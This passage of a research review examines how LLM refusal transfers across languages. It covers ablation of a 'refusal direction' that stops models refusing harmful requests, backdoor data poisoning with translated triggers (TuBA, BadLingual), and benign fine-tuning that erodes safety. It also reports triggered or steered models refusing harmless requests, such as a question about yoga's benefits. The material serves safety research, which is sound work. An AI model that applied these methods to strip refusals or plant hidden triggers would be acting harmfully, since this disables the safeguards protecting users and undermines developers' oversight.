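As a model processes a request, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token and updates the list at every layer. Arditi and colleagues recorded these numbers for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged them within each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and at several positions just after the instruction, and each difference was a candidate direction for that model. Of the candidates that changed the model's other behaviour little, they kept the one that was best at stopping refusals when removed and causing them when added.

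Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, which averaged (10, 5) for harmful requests and (7, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5.

Ablation removes the part of the activity that lies along this direction. The harmful average, (10, 5), is the sum of (6, 8), which lies along the direction, and (4, −3), which is at right angles to it. Ablation leaves (4, −3). The harmless average, (7, 1), is the sum of (3, 4) and the same (4, −3), so ablation leaves (4, −3) there too. The two averages are now identical, so the model has lost the difference that normally leads it to refuse.

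Adding the direction tends to make the model refuse harmless requests. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average of (7, 1) gives (10, 5), the harmful average. In one of the paper's examples, a model with the direction added declines to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

A real model has thousands of other dimensions, which still carry the subject and language of the request, so the model can still understand and answer it. Addition works at a single layer, but ablation has to cover every layer because a later layer could otherwise restore the removed part.

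The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction barely changed their general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where caution may help a model score well.

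The attack was much weaker on Llama 2 when the model had its default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version 4.4% of the time with the system prompt and 62.9% without it, as judged by a classifier. The system prompt made almost no difference to the largest Qwen model (78.0% with it and 79.2% without). Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so it offers little protection against a removal attack. But the Llama 2 result shows that removing the direction does not always remove everything that makes a model refuse.

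Arditi and colleagues also caution that they don't know what the direction represents. They named it the refusal direction for its effect, but it might represent an idea such as harm or danger.

### Ablation in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to their translated requests. Before calculating each language's direction, they dropped the harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, judging by the probable first word of its reply. Otherwise the average for harmful requests would have included many that the model was about to answer.

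They first removed the English refusal direction from models in the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The models then complied with substantially more harmful requests in every language, including languages in which a model had refused almost all of them.

To test whether the English direction worked in other languages only because models rely heavily on English internally, the team also calculated directions from German, Chinese and Thai, which differ in language family and script. They removed each one from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Removing each direction raised compliance to nearly 90% or higher in all the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The direction therefore doesn't have to come from English, although these models may still have learned to refuse mainly from English data.

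Removing the direction did little other damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while the MMLU score fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. For comparison, the team removed two other harmful-minus-harmless differences from the same model, taken from a different layer or position. The refusal rate was 100% after one removal and 55% after the other, and both lowered the MMLU score by more than two points. So disturbing the model's activity is not enough to stop it refusing. These tests of ability are in English, so they don't show whether the model's Thai or Korean got worse.

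A compliance rate near 90% also overstates the harm somewhat, because some replies counted as compliance are harmless. With the refusal direction removed, Gemma answered a Korean request for a campaign mocking overweight people with a campaign promoting a positive body image. Wang and colleagues note that such replies are a fairly small share of those counted.

Removing the English direction from Gemma raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so refusals in Yoruba seem to depend largely on the same direction as refusals in English. But a direction calculated from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages. It transferred somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

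### Parallel directions and the separation of prompts

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by the angles between the directions, which they measured with cosine similarity. This is 1 when two directions are parallel, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the two-number example, if the English direction is (3, 4) and the French one is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Removing the English direction would then cut the length of the French difference from 5 to 1.4. If the French direction were (4, −3), the similarity would be 0 and removing the English direction would leave the French difference unchanged.

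In all three models, the similarity between languages was consistently high around the layers the team took the directions from. This fits the ablation results but raises the question of why these models refuse less often in some languages if refusal works in much the same way in all of them.

The team's answer is that the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. A harmful request in Korean may not move the activity far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. To measure this, they used the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance from prompts of the same kind and *b* its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The prompt's score is

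(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

The scores below are averages over the prompts. A higher score means that harmful and harmless prompts form more distinct groups:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Korean | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.287 |
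| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scores higher than German, even though both models refuse most harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. The team attributes this to the harmful prompts in Yoruba lying close together, which raises the score even when they aren't far from the harmless ones. This is possible, since the same gap of 2 between *a* and *b* gives a score of 0.25 when *a* is 6 and *b* is 8, but 0.5 when *a* is 2 and *b* is 4.

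The comparison between Korean and German is another exception, besides Yoruba. Llama separates prompts slightly better in Korean than in German by this measure, yet it complied with 29.2% of the harmful requests in Korean and 3.5% in German. Apart from English's lead, the scores therefore do little to explain which languages a model refuses in.

One reason may be that the silhouette score counts distance in every direction, whereas only distance along the refusal direction should affect refusal. *Minionese* measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along a refusal direction in the same versions of Llama and Qwen, and in Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. For Qwen, the distance was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages, and for Llama it was 2.8 in English and averaged 0.75 in the others. In Yoruba, Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese, it was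 close to zero in all three models. So Llama may distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in Yoruba, but not along the direction that leads to refusal.

The team's other experiment supports its explanation better than the silhouette scores do. In six languages, not including Yoruba, the team calculated the average difference in a model's activity between harmful requests it answered and harmful requests it refused. Subtracting this difference made the model refuse at least 75% of the requests it had answered. Adding it made the model answer between 20% and 100% of the requests it had refused, depending on the model and language. This suggests that a request's position in the model's activity affects whether the model refuses it. But the reported results include no comparison with a random direction, and some samples were probably small because Gemma complied with few harmful requests in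 most of these languages.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions spanning up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and their cosine similarities were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had much the same effect on the model's behaviour, but other components of refusal remained after ablation.

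*Minionese* tested whether these additional dimensions carry over between languages. Of the five directions it fitted for each model, only the first worked well at separating harmful from harmless prompts in languages other than English. The other four gave distances near zero or pointed the wrong way in many languages. The fitting procedure rewarded separation in other languages, which partly accounts for the first direction's success. The failure of the other four is therefore more informative.

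Even if a refusal direction carries over between languages, it may not work in a different model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and applied it to Llama-3-8B. This had no measurable effect on refusal.

### Directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

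To test whether other low-resource languages are also poor sources of refusal directions, Ivanova calculated a separate direction in Qwen2.5-14B from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik prompts, then removed each one in turn and tested the model in all four languages.

The raw results are hard to compare because the languages started at very different levels. The model already complied with 92.0% of the harmful requests in Tajik, so no attack could add more than eight points there. Ivanova corrects for this with a normalised effect:

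effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The result is the share of the remaining refusals that the attack removed. An effect of 1 means that no refusals were left, and 0 means that compliance did not change. The table gives the compliance rate after each removal, with the normalised effect in brackets. The effects follow from the rounded rates in her tables, so they can differ slightly from the ones she prints:

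| Source of the direction | English (4.9% before) | Belarusian (24.7% before) | Bashkir (87.9% before) | Tajik (92.0% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.93) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

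The English direction removed at least 81% of the refusals in every language, including the two in which the model refused least. In Gemma, it removed 70% of the refusals in Yoruba, raising compliance from 57% to 87%. A direction from English can therefore work in a language that isn't safety-aligned. Alignment seems to matter more in the language the direction comes from.

The Belarusian direction was nearly as effective as the English one in English and Belarusian, although the model complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests in Belarusian to begin with. The exception is Bashkir:

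(0.895 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.016 / 0.121 ≈ 0.13

Ivanova calls this effect weak but still positive, though it may be due to chance. Of 572 requests in Bashkir, the model refused about 69 before the removal and about 60 after it. The 95% confidence interval for compliance after the removal runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, which includes the 87.9% measured before it.

A negative effect means that the model refused more often after the removal, and it can be far below −1 when there were few refusals at the start. The −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests corresponds to a drop in compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%. That drop is too large to be chance, so removing the direction did affect the model's replies in Bashkir, but it increased refusals, whereas removing a refusal direction should reduce them.

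Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language she tested. This describes the Bashkir direction fairly well, since it left compliance in English almost unchanged and had only a modest effect in Belarusian. It doesn't fit the Tajik direction, which raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%:

(0.719 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.472 / 0.753 ≈ 0.63

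Removing the Tajik direction thus eliminated about 63% of refusals in Belarusian. The 95% interval for compliance, 68.2% to 75.5%, is far above the starting rate. The effect is larger than that of removing the Belarusian direction in Tajik (0.56), which she counts as successful transfer. In English, removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 30% of refusals, raising compliance from 4.9% to 33.2%.

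Her results therefore support the narrower conclusion that directions from languages with few refusals (Bashkir and Tajik) transfer less well than directions from English or Belarusian. Even so, one of the two removed most refusals in another language. Both had a larger effect in Belarusian than in English, perhaps because refusals in Belarusian were easier to remove to begin with.

The reason for the weaker transfer is also uncertain. If the model refuses few harmful requests in a language, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages will mostly reflect the prompts' subject or wording rather than refusal. Poor translation could have a similar effect, especially in Bashkir, where the translations are least certain. If some Bashkir requests lost their harmful meaning, the two averages would be closer together, and the difference between them would be a less reliable guide to refusal.

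These results come from one model, and Bashkir and Tajik are only two languages. The test should be fairly easy to repeat with Gemma-2-9B, where the Yoruba direction worked better than in Llama or Qwen. If the quality of a direction depends on how often the model refuses in the source language, directions from Bashkir and Tajik should work better in models that refuse more often in those languages.

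### When directions are not parallel

Parallel directions can explain why an attack transfers between English and German, but an attack can also transfer when the directions are not parallel. At the layer where Ivanova compared the languages, the Bashkir direction was nearly at right angles to the English one (cosine similarity of about −0.01). Removing the English direction still eliminated 81% of refusals in Bashkir.

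The two findings are compatible if the Bashkir direction is a poor measure of refusal in Bashkir. The model answered most harmful requests in Bashkir, so the average over those prompts contains little of whatever produces a refusal. Its few refusals in Bashkir may have depended on the same direction as its refusals in English, in which case removing that direction would stop them too. No one has yet tested this by calculating a Bashkir direction only from requests the model clearly refused.

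The choice of layer is another possible reason. The comparison used layer 30 of this 48-layer model, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. Comparing directions at only one layer can therefore miss similarity at other layers. It would be useful to know whether a Bashkir direction taken from layers 35 to 40 transfers better.

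The same caution applies to *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), which compared the English refusal direction with harmful-minus-harmless differences in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts and wrote versions adapted to local culture.

The study's main measure is the share of the English difference that another language retains. If the English difference is (3, 4) and another language's is (1, 1), the part of the second that lies along the first has a length of 1.4. That is 28% of the English length of 5. These are the results for the direct translations at layer 16:

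| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%, with a cosine similarity of 0.46 to English. The locally adapted prompts gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references probably don't explain the low figures. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training doesn't reliably transfer to these languages inside the models, and that the languages lack a shared representation of harm.

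The measurements are good evidence that the parallel directions found in German, Thai and other languages with more data don't extend to every language. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because the team did not remove the direction or look at the models' replies, and its calculation includes harmful prompts whether or not the model would have refused them. The English direction can also control refusals in a language whose own direction is at right angles to it, as it does in Bashkir.

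Results can be quite different for a model built for several languages, such as Sarvam-30B, which its developer designed for English and the major Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) compared the difference in the model's activations between harmful and harmless prompts across languages. Around the middle of the network, the differences in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had cosine similarities of about 0.90 with the English one. The amount of text a model has seen in a language may therefore affect how similar these differences are. However, they were almost at right angles to the change that accompanied an actual refusal, so their similarity doesn't prove that the languages share a refusal direction.

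### Adding the direction to restore refusal

If removing a direction stops refusal in many languages, adding it might make a model safer in languages where it refuses too little. Wang and colleagues added directions from English, German and Thai and tested the models with harmful requests. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance from 58% to 28%.

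Ivanova found much the same pattern with the English direction. Harmful compliance fell from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Adding the direction eliminated slightly more than half of the harmful compliance in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Yoruba was therefore not an exception, although this is based on only three languages and two models.

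These tests measured replies to harmful requests, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Arditi and colleagues had already used the same kind of addition to make models refuse harmless requests. Whether a defence causes such refusals matters as much as how far it reduces compliance with harmful requests.

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, measured both effects. The method raises the activity along an English direction only when it is below a chosen level, so it leaves requests that already score highly alone. The table shows the best results for some of the models and languages:

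| Model | Language | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Igala | +75 points | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Yoruba | +25 points | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Igala | +49 points | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yoruba | +35 points | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hausa | +51 points | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Igala | +81 points | 100% |

The method worked well in Mistral and Qwen for Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers. In Llama-3-8B, it made the model refuse every harmless request as well. According to the paper's abstract, Mistral and Qwen refused fewer than 8% of harmless requests, but the detailed results show that Qwen refused half of the harmless requests in Hausa at the strongest setting.

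Many of the added refusals may not be genuine. Faruna read 128 of the replies, and most of the smaller models' counted refusals among them were statements of uncertainty about the language. A model that replies this way gives no harmful help, but it hasn't recognised the request as harmful either. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, refusals rose by 96 to 100 points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa, and at least 84% of the counted refusals in the two languages checked were genuine. Faruna did not measure how many harmless requests the larger model refused.

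In Arabic, adding the English direction had the opposite effect. It lowered the refusal rate from 11% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Faruna concludes that the English direction doesn't fit Arabic in any of the models and warns against using the method in that language.

That conclusion conflicts with the 14-language test, which included Arabic and found that adding the direction consistently reduced compliance. The starting rates conflict too. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16.3% of the harmful requests in Arabic, so it refused about 84%, while Faruna found that the same model refused 11%. Different requests might explain part of the gap, but Faruna's test may also have failed to recognise many Arabic refusals. The table for Llama-3-8B has a clearer error. It lists a 21-point rise in Arabic refusals from a starting rate of 90%, which would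 bring the total above 100%. Until someone repeats the Arabic test with human readers, it is weak evidence that the English direction fails in Arabic.

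## Hidden triggers and harmless fine-tuning that weaken safety across languages

A tester can detect a removal attack by sending the model a harmful request, because the model will answer it. Training in one language can also affect a model's behaviour in other languages in ways that are harder to notice. An attacker can poison the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A developer can accidentally weaken refusal while using harmless text to teach a model a new language.

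### How a backdoor differs from a removal attack

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. An ordinary safety test would probably miss the backdoor in any language, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. For a backdoor to transfer, the trigger must also produce the planted behaviour when it appears in another language.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, tested this with three planted behaviours: replying with a fixed hateful phrase, refusing harmless requests with a plausible excuse, and mentioning a particular brand. None of these makes a model answer harmful requests, so the experiments show how planted behaviour spreads between languages but give only indirect evidence about the loss of refusal. The attack success rate here is the percentage of trigger-containing requests that produce the planted behaviour.

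### One or two poisoned languages in BLOOM

Most of the tests used the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. The team poisoned a small part of the training data in one or two of 12 languages, then trained the model to follow instructions in all 12. For the tests, they translated the trigger into each language.

Poisoning a single language had little effect on the others, on average. For the hateful phrase, the attack's success rate was at least 99% in the poisoned language. Across the 132 pairings of a poisoned language with a different one, the detailed results in *TuBA* show an average success rate of only 7.5%, with just five pairings above 50%. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Poisoning the Japanese data produced a success rate of 82.2% in Korean, while poisoning the Korean data produced 2.3% in Japanese.

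Poisoning two languages worked much better. These are the success rates after the team poisoned the Spanish and Indonesian data:

| Test language | Hateful phrase | Refusal in English | Refusal in the request's language | Brand mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
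| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The paper's abstract reports success above 90% in more than seven of 12 languages for models such as BLOOM and GPT-4o. In these BLOOM results, exactly seven languages pass 90% for three of the four behaviours, including the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian. For these three behaviours, the backdoor therefore passed 90% in five languages whose data was not poisoned. Leaving out the two poisoned languages also lowers the average for the hateful phrase from 61.6% to 53.9%.

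He and colleagues attribute the low rates at the bottom of the table to BLOOM's pretraining data, which did not include Russian, German, Japanese, Thai or Korean. A model that has learned little of a language may fail to detect a translated trigger in it. But when the team poisoned Portuguese and Vietnamese instead, the hateful phrase appeared in 100% of the Russian tests, so missing pretraining data can't be the whole explanation.

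### GPT-4o and the 26-language test

The team also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the hateful phrase, so these tests mainly measured needless refusals. This time, poisoning the data in one language was enough for the attack to spread to others. Across 12 languages, GPT-4o refused an average of 99.5% of harmless requests containing the trigger when the French data was poisoned, and 99.7% when the Chinese data was poisoned.

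In another test, the team wrote the request and the trigger in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and asked GPT-4o to reply in one of 26 languages. The average success rate was 99%, which is the paper's best-known figure. The rate was lowest for replies in Yoruba, at 95.7% when the poisoned language was French and 88.7% when it was Chinese.

This scenario is easier in one respect, because the model never has to recognise the trigger in a new language, though He and colleagues describe it as more challenging. The test shows that a planted refusal can appear in many output languages. The evidence that translated triggers work comes from the 12-language test.

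GPT-4o could evidently write refusals in Yoruba when something prompted it to. If the smaller models that seldom refuse in Yoruba are also able to write refusals in it, their problem is more likely to be recognising harmful requests than writing refusals.

The attack's average success rate on GPT-4o stayed above 95% for each of four paraphrases of the trigger, which suggests that the model had learned the trigger's meaning and not just its wording. That would also help explain why translations of the trigger work.

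However, a trigger that works by its meaning might appear by accident in ordinary requests. To check normal behaviour, the team tested the poisoned BLOOM models on four multilingual benchmarks of reasoning and language understanding, and scores changed by less than four percentage points in every language. These benchmarks measure ability, so they could miss an occasional needless refusal.

### Whether more capable models are more susceptible

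He et al. conclude that more powerful models are more susceptible to backdoors that transfer between languages, and part of their evidence is strong. Larger versions of BLOOM were more vulnerable than smaller ones. Attacks meant to produce refusals in the language of the request had nearly twice the average success rate on the 7.1-billion-parameter version as on the 560-million-parameter one. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the team poisoned only Thai data, the average attack success rate in the other languages was 3.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 95.0% for GPT-4o.

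The pattern doesn't hold between model families. Google's Gemma 7B averaged 95% in three of the scenarios, more than BLOOM. Llama 3 does better than Gemma on several public tests of ability, but its rate was below 12% for both the hateful phrase and refusals in English. Some of this gap came from the scoring, because these tests counted only English replies and Llama 3 tended to give the planted reply in the language of the request. Counting replies in other languages raised its rate considerably, but it was still lower than the other models' rates.

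Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, provide further evidence against a general rule. They trained three models of similar size to rate how toxic a text is, with a backdoor that made the models label neutral text as toxic. They poisoned one of six languages at a time and used the same trigger in all six. Their published averages include the poisoned language. The table separates it from the others:

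| Model | Success in the poisoned language | Success in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 74.8% | 1.2% |

Although Aya's developers designed it for many languages, its backdoors usually worked in the poisoned language but hardly transferred to others. This can't be because the model failed to understand a translated trigger, since the trigger stayed the same across languages.

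Even in Gemma, transfer depended on which language the backdoor was planted in. A backdoor planted in English worked on 92.6% of the Hindi texts, but one planted in Hindi worked on less than 2% of the texts in any other language. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on a model's architecture and the mix of languages in its pretraining data.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that more capable models are more susceptible. The experiments support this claim for different sizes of BLOOM and for the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, but they don't support using capability to predict which of two unrelated models is safer. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so these results can't show how susceptible today's leading models are.

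### Defences that work in only some languages

Defenses against backdoors may also fail to carry over between languages. A filter tested by He and colleagues removes suspicious words from the input before the model reads it. For the GPT-4o model trained on poisoned French data, the filter lowered the attack's success rate from 95.3% to 44.7% in Japanese and from 100% to 58.0% in Thai, but the rate stayed at 100% in German, Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese.

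Further training on harmless examples in all 12 languages lowered the average success rate for the hateful phrase in BLOOM only from 61.6% to 53.9%. The one defence that nearly eliminated the backdoors compares the model's output with that of a clean reference model, so the developer needs a reference model they can trust. When the team used a reference model with a backdoor of its own, the defence blocked the original backdoor but let the reference model's backdoor through in 55% to 61% of cases.

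In some attacks, the language itself is the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes BadLingual, in which a model misbehaves only when the input is in one chosen language, such as German. Here the attacker doesn't want the behaviour to transfer, and safety tests in other languages would miss it. CL-Attack uses a particular combination of languages as its trigger. It requires poisoned training data, unlike the mixed-language prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards, and it stops working if the combination changes.

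### Teaching a model a new language

Safety can also weaken when nobody has poisoned the data. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) trained a small Llama 3 chat model on harmless instructions and answers in three languages new to the model. One was Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text. The other two were artificial, one made by altering Newari words and the other by writing English in different symbols. For two of the five resulting models, the training data also included translations between English and the new language.

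The researchers then sent each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both in English and in its new language. GPT-4o judged the replies as safe, unsafe or neutral. The table also includes an OpenAI model that they trained on 4,000 harmless examples:

| Model and training data | Unsafe in English | Safe in English | Unsafe in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Newari | 32% | 61% | 44% |
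| Llama 3, Newari and translations | 44% | 55% | 49% |
| Llama 3, altered Newari | 28% | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3, altered Newari and translations | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| Llama 3, encoded English | 32% | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, new language | 7% | 93% | 31% |

The English results are the best evidence that existing protection weakened. The paper gives no results for the original models, but the closely related Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all harmful English requests in Wang and colleagues' test. Although the requests and judges differed, a gap this large suggests that much of the 28% to 44% was new. The 7% for GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because the model might have scored the same before training. The paper also calls this model GPT-4o mini in the text and GPT-4o in the table, so it is unclear which one was tested.

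The rates in the new languages are higher, but they may not measure a loss of safety. The original Llama 3 did not recognise these languages, so it had no working refusals in them to lose. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer in a new language, but its refusal training may not have extended to that language.

An experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports this reading. The researchers taught it a new language through examples in the prompt, without changing the model, and it gave unsafe replies to 57% of the requests in that language. According to the paper's text, no attack in English succeeded. However, the table lists all 100 English replies as unsafe, probably because two columns are swapped.

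Upadhayay and Behzadan also conclude that adding translations made the models less safe in English. For Newari, unsafe replies rose from 32% to 44%, and safe ones fell from 61% to 55%. For altered Newari, however, both unsafe and safe replies rose, the latter from 46% to 50%, because neutral replies fell from 26% to 8%. In that case, the translations may mostly have made vague or confused answers clearer.

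### Whether refusal depends on English

Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that their results arise because the safeguards depend on the model processing a request through English. They estimated which words were most probable at each of Llama 3's 32 layers while it answered 51 harmful questions in the new languages. Words in the new language became more probable only from about layer 25. In those late layers, English words were more probable in safe replies than in unsafe ones.

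This fits their explanation, but the pattern could have a simpler cause. If the model tended to write its refusals partly in English, safe replies would contain more English whatever the reason for refusing. The models that had learned from translations also favoured English more, yet they gave more unsafe replies, when they should have given fewer if English protected them. With Newari, the number rose from 36 to 47 of the 51 questions.

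### Why a Turkish model stayed safe

Harmless training in another language doesn't always cause this much damage. The Turkish adaptation of Llama-3.1 in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* stayed about as safe as the original until the team attacked it. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- Llama-3.1 had probably seen a good deal of Turkish during pretraining, so its refusals may already have worked in Turkish. Newari was nearly new to Llama 3, and the artificial languages were entirely new.
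- The Turkish training data may have included some refusals.
- The tests differed in strictness. The Turkish test required two judges to agree, while *Tongue-Tied* used one, with instructions to count a harmful answer as unsafe even if it came with ethical advice.
- The team needed a safe model to attack, so it may have chosen the Turkish one because it had stayed safe.

Further training in general, rather than the new language, may have weakened Llama 3. Upadhayay and Behzadan point to earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning in a familiar language also damaged refusal, and Wei, Huang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in Llama 2. *Tongue-Tied* includes no model trained on the same instructions in ordinary English, so its experiment can't separate the two effects.

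More recent evidence is limited. Lemofouet and colleagues write in their 2026 review that researchers have reported this loss of safety but seldom evaluated it. They see a particular risk for developers who adapt models to African languages without checking and repairing safety afterwards. The effect also varied greatly between languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, so results in Newari or Turkish do not reliably predict results in Hausa.

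A better test would train three copies of one current model on the same harmless instructions, one in English, one in another language in which the model performs well, and one in a language in which it performs poorly. Comparing how often each copy refuses harmful English requests before and after training would show whether training in the weaker language reduces refusals more. Developers who adapt a model to a new language could make the same comparison, and should also test refusals in the new language, because they may never have worked there.

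## Why removal carries over more readily than protection

Safety training in English has protected models in other languages in some experiments and barely helped in others. Attacks that remove refusal in English have had more consistent effects. The table compares the main experiments, starting with those on protection:

| What researchers trained or attacked | Where they tested it | What carried over | Strength of the evidence |
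|---|---|---|---|
| Training against toxic text in English | 17 languages | Most of the benefit (in mGPT, prompts with a toxic result fell from 46.8% to 3.9%) | Strong for toxicity, but no test of refusal |
| Refusal training of Llama 2 in English | Nine other languages | Very little (the harmful rate fell by 43 points in English and 4 in four high-resource languages) | Moderate, because most replies were irrelevant |
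| Refusal training of newer models in English | Several other languages | Large gains in Llama-3.1, mixed results in Gemma and Qwen | Weak, because results conflict |
| TRACE, trained on 400 single exchanges | Seven multi-turn attacks | For Llama-3.1, attack success fell from 59.9% to 27.1% | Moderate, from one team |
| Fine-tuning attack in English on two models | Chinese and French | 87% to 98% of refusals disappeared | Strong, but both models are old |
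| Fine-tuning attacks in nine languages, one at a time | The other eight languages | For English attacks on Qwen-2, 61% to 96% of the rise seen in English | Strong, though from single runs |
| Removal of a German, Chinese or Thai refusal direction | 14 languages | Compliance of nearly 90% or more in safety-aligned languages | Strong for those languages |
| Removal of the English direction from Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik | 81% to 100% of refusals disappeared | Moderate, from one model |
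| Fine-tuning attack on single exchanges | Conversations of up to four turns | Unsafe second answers in 28 of 30 conversations | Weak, with no unaltered model for comparison |
| Removal of a direction found in chat | Agents with tools | Anything from all remaining refusals to no clear effect | Weak |
| Backdoor planted in one language | 11 other languages | 7.5% success on average in BLOOM, nearly 100% in GPT-4o | Strong for triggers, indirect for refusal |

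The contrast is clearest in Llama 2, because one team trained it, another attacked it, and both tested it in French and Chinese. Supervised safety training in English lowered its average harmful response rate across the two languages only from 73% to 72%. The English fine-tuning attack removed 91% of its refusals in French and 98% in Chinese. The teams used different versions of the model and different measures, so these results can't show exactly how large the difference is.

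There is good evidence that the removal of safety training carries over between languages more reliably than its protection does. Several teams have found that removal carries over, using both fine-tuning and ablation on models from five families. Protection sometimes carries over too, as it did from English in Llama-3.1-8B.

For conversations, there is too little evidence to show that removal carries over more readily than protection. TRACE provided a good deal of protection in conversations using only single exchanges, and the one test of a fine-tuning attack in conversations lacked a proper control. It is also unclear how much multi-turn attacks succeed because of the multiple turns rather than the attacker's extra effort.

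### Recognising harm and declining to help

One explanation is that models refuse in two steps, first recognising that a request is harmful and then declining it. If models decline in much the same way in every language but recognise harm less well outside English, an attack that stops them from declining would work in all of them, while improving their recognition of harm in English might help only in English.

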